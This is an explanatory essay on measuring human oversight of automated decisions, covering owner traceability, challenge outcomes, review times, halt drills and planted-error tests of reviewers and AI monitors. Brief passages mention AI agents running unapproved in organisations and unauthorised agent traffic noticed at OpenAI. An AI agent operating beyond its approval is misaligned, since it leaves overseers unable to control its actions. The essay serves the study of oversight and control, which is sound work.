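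*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the companies that develop the most advanced AI, but it extends the same questions to banks and hospitals. The paper says an institution that claims to control a system should name a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement began, and provide a number that someone else can measure. The institution should also have a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that it doesn't. The paper concedes that the theories behind these ideas do not prove they will work. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if institutions adopt it.

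No field trial seems to have tested whether publishing any of these figures makes a bank, hospital or public agency more accountable.

### Six candidate measures

The proposals suggest six measures that an agency could calculate for its automated decisions.

| Measure | Definition | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable owner | Sampled decisions whose owner an auditor can find and question ÷ all sampled decisions | Who had which powers on the date of each decision |
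| Changed after a challenge | Challenged decisions that changed ÷ all challenged decisions | Dated challenges and outcomes, and the total number of decisions |
| Catch rate, with wrongful reversal rate | Wrong outputs reversed ÷ wrong outputs reviewed; correct outputs reversed ÷ correct outputs reviewed | Cases with a known right answer |
| Time and caseload | Minutes spent on each case; cases per reviewer per day | Logs of when reviewers opened and closed each file |
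| Time to correction | Days from a complaint until the person receives the corrected outcome | Complaint and payment dates, including unresolved cases |
| Tested stop | Whether anyone has halted the system, for real or in a drill, and how long it took | Dated records of halts and drills |

#### Owners and challenges

An auditor could test ownership by drawing 200 refusals at random and asking the agency who could have changed each one. Suppose the agency names someone for 150 of them, but the named person agrees that she had this authority and explains the refusal in only 90 cases. The agency could advertise that 75% of the refusals had an owner, while the auditor would report 45%.

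An agency could raise the figure most easily by putting one director's name on every case, even if she has no practical way to reopen a claim. It could also name its most junior reviewers, making them a "moral crumple zone" who take the blame for decisions they had little control over. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named person to be senior enough for the name to mean something. They would also give every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, because an agent can keep running after the person who set it up has moved on. In a survey they cite, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. They warn that this figure is rough, since the survey was run for a company that sells control tools.

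The same paper argues that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop the system. A changed decision is good evidence that someone had the power to act on an objection. But suppose 100 refused claimants challenge their refusals and the agency changes 40. It then introduces a ten-page form, which only the 20 people with the strongest cases complete, and it changes 16 of those refusals. The share of challenges that succeed doubles from 40% to 80%, although 24 fewer people receive a correction. The agency should therefore publish the number of challenges as well. Staff could also inflate the share by recording trivial objections and accepting them. They could also log a serious objection only after the decision, when it was too late to matter.

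#### Time for the reviewer and the claimant

A reviewer with 60 files and a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If an experienced colleague needs ten minutes to read such a file properly, the reviewer can do the same for at most 42 of the 60. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article about oversight of AI that writes and tests software, proposes a similar check that compares the median review time with the time available.

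The median review time can hide hurried reviews. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each of 51 files and five seconds on each of another 49 has a median of 12 minutes. The share of reviews that take less than ten minutes, 49% in this case, shows the hurried reviews more clearly. Staff can distort both measures by leaving files open during lunch, which makes reviews look longer than they were.

HMRC could not calculate how long it took to restore families' Child Benefit. An agency that can calculate this may still choose a method that makes it look faster. Suppose 100 families complain about wrongful suspensions. The agency restores 45 payments in a median of ten days, while the other 55 families are still waiting after 90 days. It could report the ten-day median for completed cases, although the median for all 100 families is more than 90 days. It could also shorten the recorded time by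 closing a complaint and asking the family to start again, so the measure should cover the whole period from the first complaint until the money arrives.

An agency can also measure how long it takes to recognise a fault in the whole system. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, whose engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

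#### The power to stop

If software refuses 500 people an hour and takes four hours to halt, it will refuse 2,000 more people after someone gives the order. A drill can reveal this delay, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes the time to halt among its indicators. The number of halts is harder to interpret, because frequent halts may mean that supervisors are alert or that the agency keeps launching bad software.

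An unannounced drill is better evidence than a scheduled one, which an agency could stage on a quiet Sunday with the supplier's engineers standing by. Officials also need a fallback, such as the manual processing the ICO suggests, because halting the software without one might cut off everyone's payments. Even a realistic drill can't show whether an official would halt a system that the agency had spent a lot of money on, as one in Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

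### Planting errors to see who catches them

In a seeded-error test, an agency places outputs it knows are wrong in reviewers' queues and counts how many they catch. Because the testers know the right answers, they can tell good overrides from bad ones, which they can't do from a raw override rate.

Suppose an agency plants 40 wrongful refusals and its reviewers reverse 22, a catch rate of 55%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to 69%, using the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples than the standard formula. The agency therefore can't tell from this test whether its reviewers catch more than half of wrongful refusals.

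It also needs to know how often reviewers reverse correct refusals, since a reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch all 40 errors. The table applies two possible results to the earlier example, in which software that is 96% accurate before review refuses 1,100 claims, 250 of them wrongly.

| | Cautious reviewers | Bold reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 55% | 80% |
| Wrongful reversal rate | 10% | 29% |
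| Wrongful refusals corrected | 138 | 200 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 85 | 247 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 96.5% | 95.5% |

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well people can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and how readily they report an error. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful reversal rate), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The cautious reviewers score about 1.41 and the bold ones about 1.40, so they are equally good at spotting errors, but the bold ones reverse more decisions. They pay 62 more entitled families and 162 more people with no right to the benefit, and somebody in the agency has to choose between these outcomes and defend the choice.

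*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing its decisions. This would expose reviewers who accept every decision, but it would not show whether the others override the right ones. The cautious reviewers override about 20% of refusals, close to the 23% that are wrong, yet 38% of their reversals are mistakes.

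*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents and reporting the share that neither automatic monitors nor staff notice. Suppose an agency plants 100 errors, automatic checks catch 60, and reviewers catch 22 of the remaining 40. The share missed is 18%, which is the figure that matters most to claimants. But if the agency publishes only that figure, outsiders cannot tell that reviewers missed 45% of the errors that reached them.

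The agency should also find out why reviewers missed the other 18. If ten of those case files never contained the letter that would have proved entitlement, the agency has to change what reviewers can see.

#### A score for one reviewer

If eight reviewers share the 40 planted errors, each sees five. A reviewer who catches three has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 23% to 88%, so it would be unfair to discipline or reward her on that basis. The agency would need about 95 planted errors per reviewer to narrow the margin to ten percentage points either way, and about 160 per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one who catches 55% of errors and one who catches 70%.

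If planted errors make up 1% of a reviewer's cases, she has to review 9,500 cases to see 95 of them. At ten minutes a case, that takes almost 1,600 hours, or about a year's work. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but might also make her more alert than usual.

#### Evidence from hospitals and airports

The closest precedent in a working institution comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

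The settings also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an agency testing its reviewers in a training room will overestimate how many rare errors they catch at work. Evans and colleagues thought their method could become part of routine quality checks, but each radiologist saw only about eight of the inserted cases, too few to produce individual scores. The study also tested how well radiologists find cancer, not how they respond to wrong advice from software.

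Many airports score individual screeners using threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who detect the image learn immediately that it was a test, and that any screener whose monthly performance falls below a standard must have more training.

The catch rates may be too high because some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport where staff caught 88% of them. About 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. A benefits agency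 could have the same problem if its invented claimants had no previous addresses or unusually tidy payslips.

Planted errors measure vigilance but may not make people better at finding real errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared inserted test cases with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. In the first of two laboratory experiments, the test cases changed how readily people reported a tumour. Neither experiment produced convincing evidence that the test cases made people better at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

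Catch rates also depend on which errors are planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where information had been deleted from a paper. A benefits reviewer faces the same difficulty when the document that would prove a claim is missing from the file. A manager who wanted a high catch rate could plant only obvious contradictions. Litvak did not count false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

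An agency could make its test more realistic by reusing past refusals that investigators have confirmed were wrong, with the names changed. But that would leave out the kinds of error that nobody has detected. The agency would also have to replace the test cases regularly, because staff would start to recognise them.

#### The ethics of testing in a live queue

If an agency tests a reviewer by attaching a wrong output to a real claim and the reviewer misses it, a family could lose its income. Evans and her colleagues avoided a similar risk by giving the inserted cases fictitious names and blocking any official report on them. A radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a test. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent.

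Even if the cases are invented, forty files at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours that reviewers could have spent on real claimants. An agency that tests its staff routinely also can't rely on consent in the same way, because employees may not feel free to refuse. It could at least tell them that tests take place, without saying when, and use the first results to improve training and software rather than to punish anyone.

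The ICO suggests a more troubling exercise, which it calls mystery shopping. If a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the organisation gives her deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether she keeps to her judgement. This would test whether she can resist pressure, which a planted error does not test. But on a real claim, the misleading information could lead her to abandon a correct decision, so the claim would have to be fictitious. The ICO's toolkit lists the exercise as an option and gives no further instructions.

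### Goodhart's law and the paperwork objection

Each of these measures could stop working once managers have to meet a target for it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later summed this up as the rule that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains that people change their behaviour in response to a measure, which makes the measure invalid.

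*Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Goodhart's point from a related one by the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw that people exploit the metrics used to judge them. A reviewer who leaves files open during lunch is exploiting a metric. But review times can lose their meaning even if nobody cheats. Suppose reviewers usually take longer only when they are reading closely. If the agency then requires at least ten minutes for every file, it can no longer use review times to tell careful reviewers from bored ones.

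Accountability measures can also make people defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite surgeons who could keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a caseworker whose name appears on every decision may choose whichever outcome is easiest to defend. The paper therefore recommends judging decisions by whether they were reasonable on the evidence available, rather than by their outcomes.

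A broader objection is that measuring accountability turns it into paperwork. Organisations often adopt procedures that make them look respectable but have little effect on their daily work, a pattern sociologists call decoupling. The paperwork also takes staff time. An agency that spent two minutes recording the owner of each of its 10,000 claims would use 333 hours a year, more than the 183 hours an officer would need to review every refusal. Recording owners only for refusals would take 37 hours, so the objection is strongest against rules that cover every decision regardless of what is at stake.

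Abandoning numbers would also have drawbacks. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, a case study of auditing in industry, notes that organisations want to demonstrate tangible improvements and that auditors need a baseline for their judgements. Without a catch rate, nobody could contradict an agency's claim that its reviewers are vigilant.

Pairing the numbers with case reviews by an outside forum is the best reply to both objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect organisations to game any published figure from the day it matters. They want an independent supervisor to keep the raw logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change in how the organisation counts. An auditor could draw 30 refusals at random, read the files and question the named owners. If 10% of refusals have an owner in name only, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them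 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The agency can't prepare by improving a few files, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will choose.

The figures would still help the auditor decide where to look. The auditor should sample more cases from an office with a low catch rate or many five-second reviews, and can interview staff to establish whether they were careless, overworked or afraid to disagree with the software.

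This arrangement depends on a forum that is willing to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years but never used its strongest sanction, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An auditor of benefit refusals would need at least the authority to make the agency reopen the cases it got wrong, and enough independence that the agency could not dismiss her for doing so.
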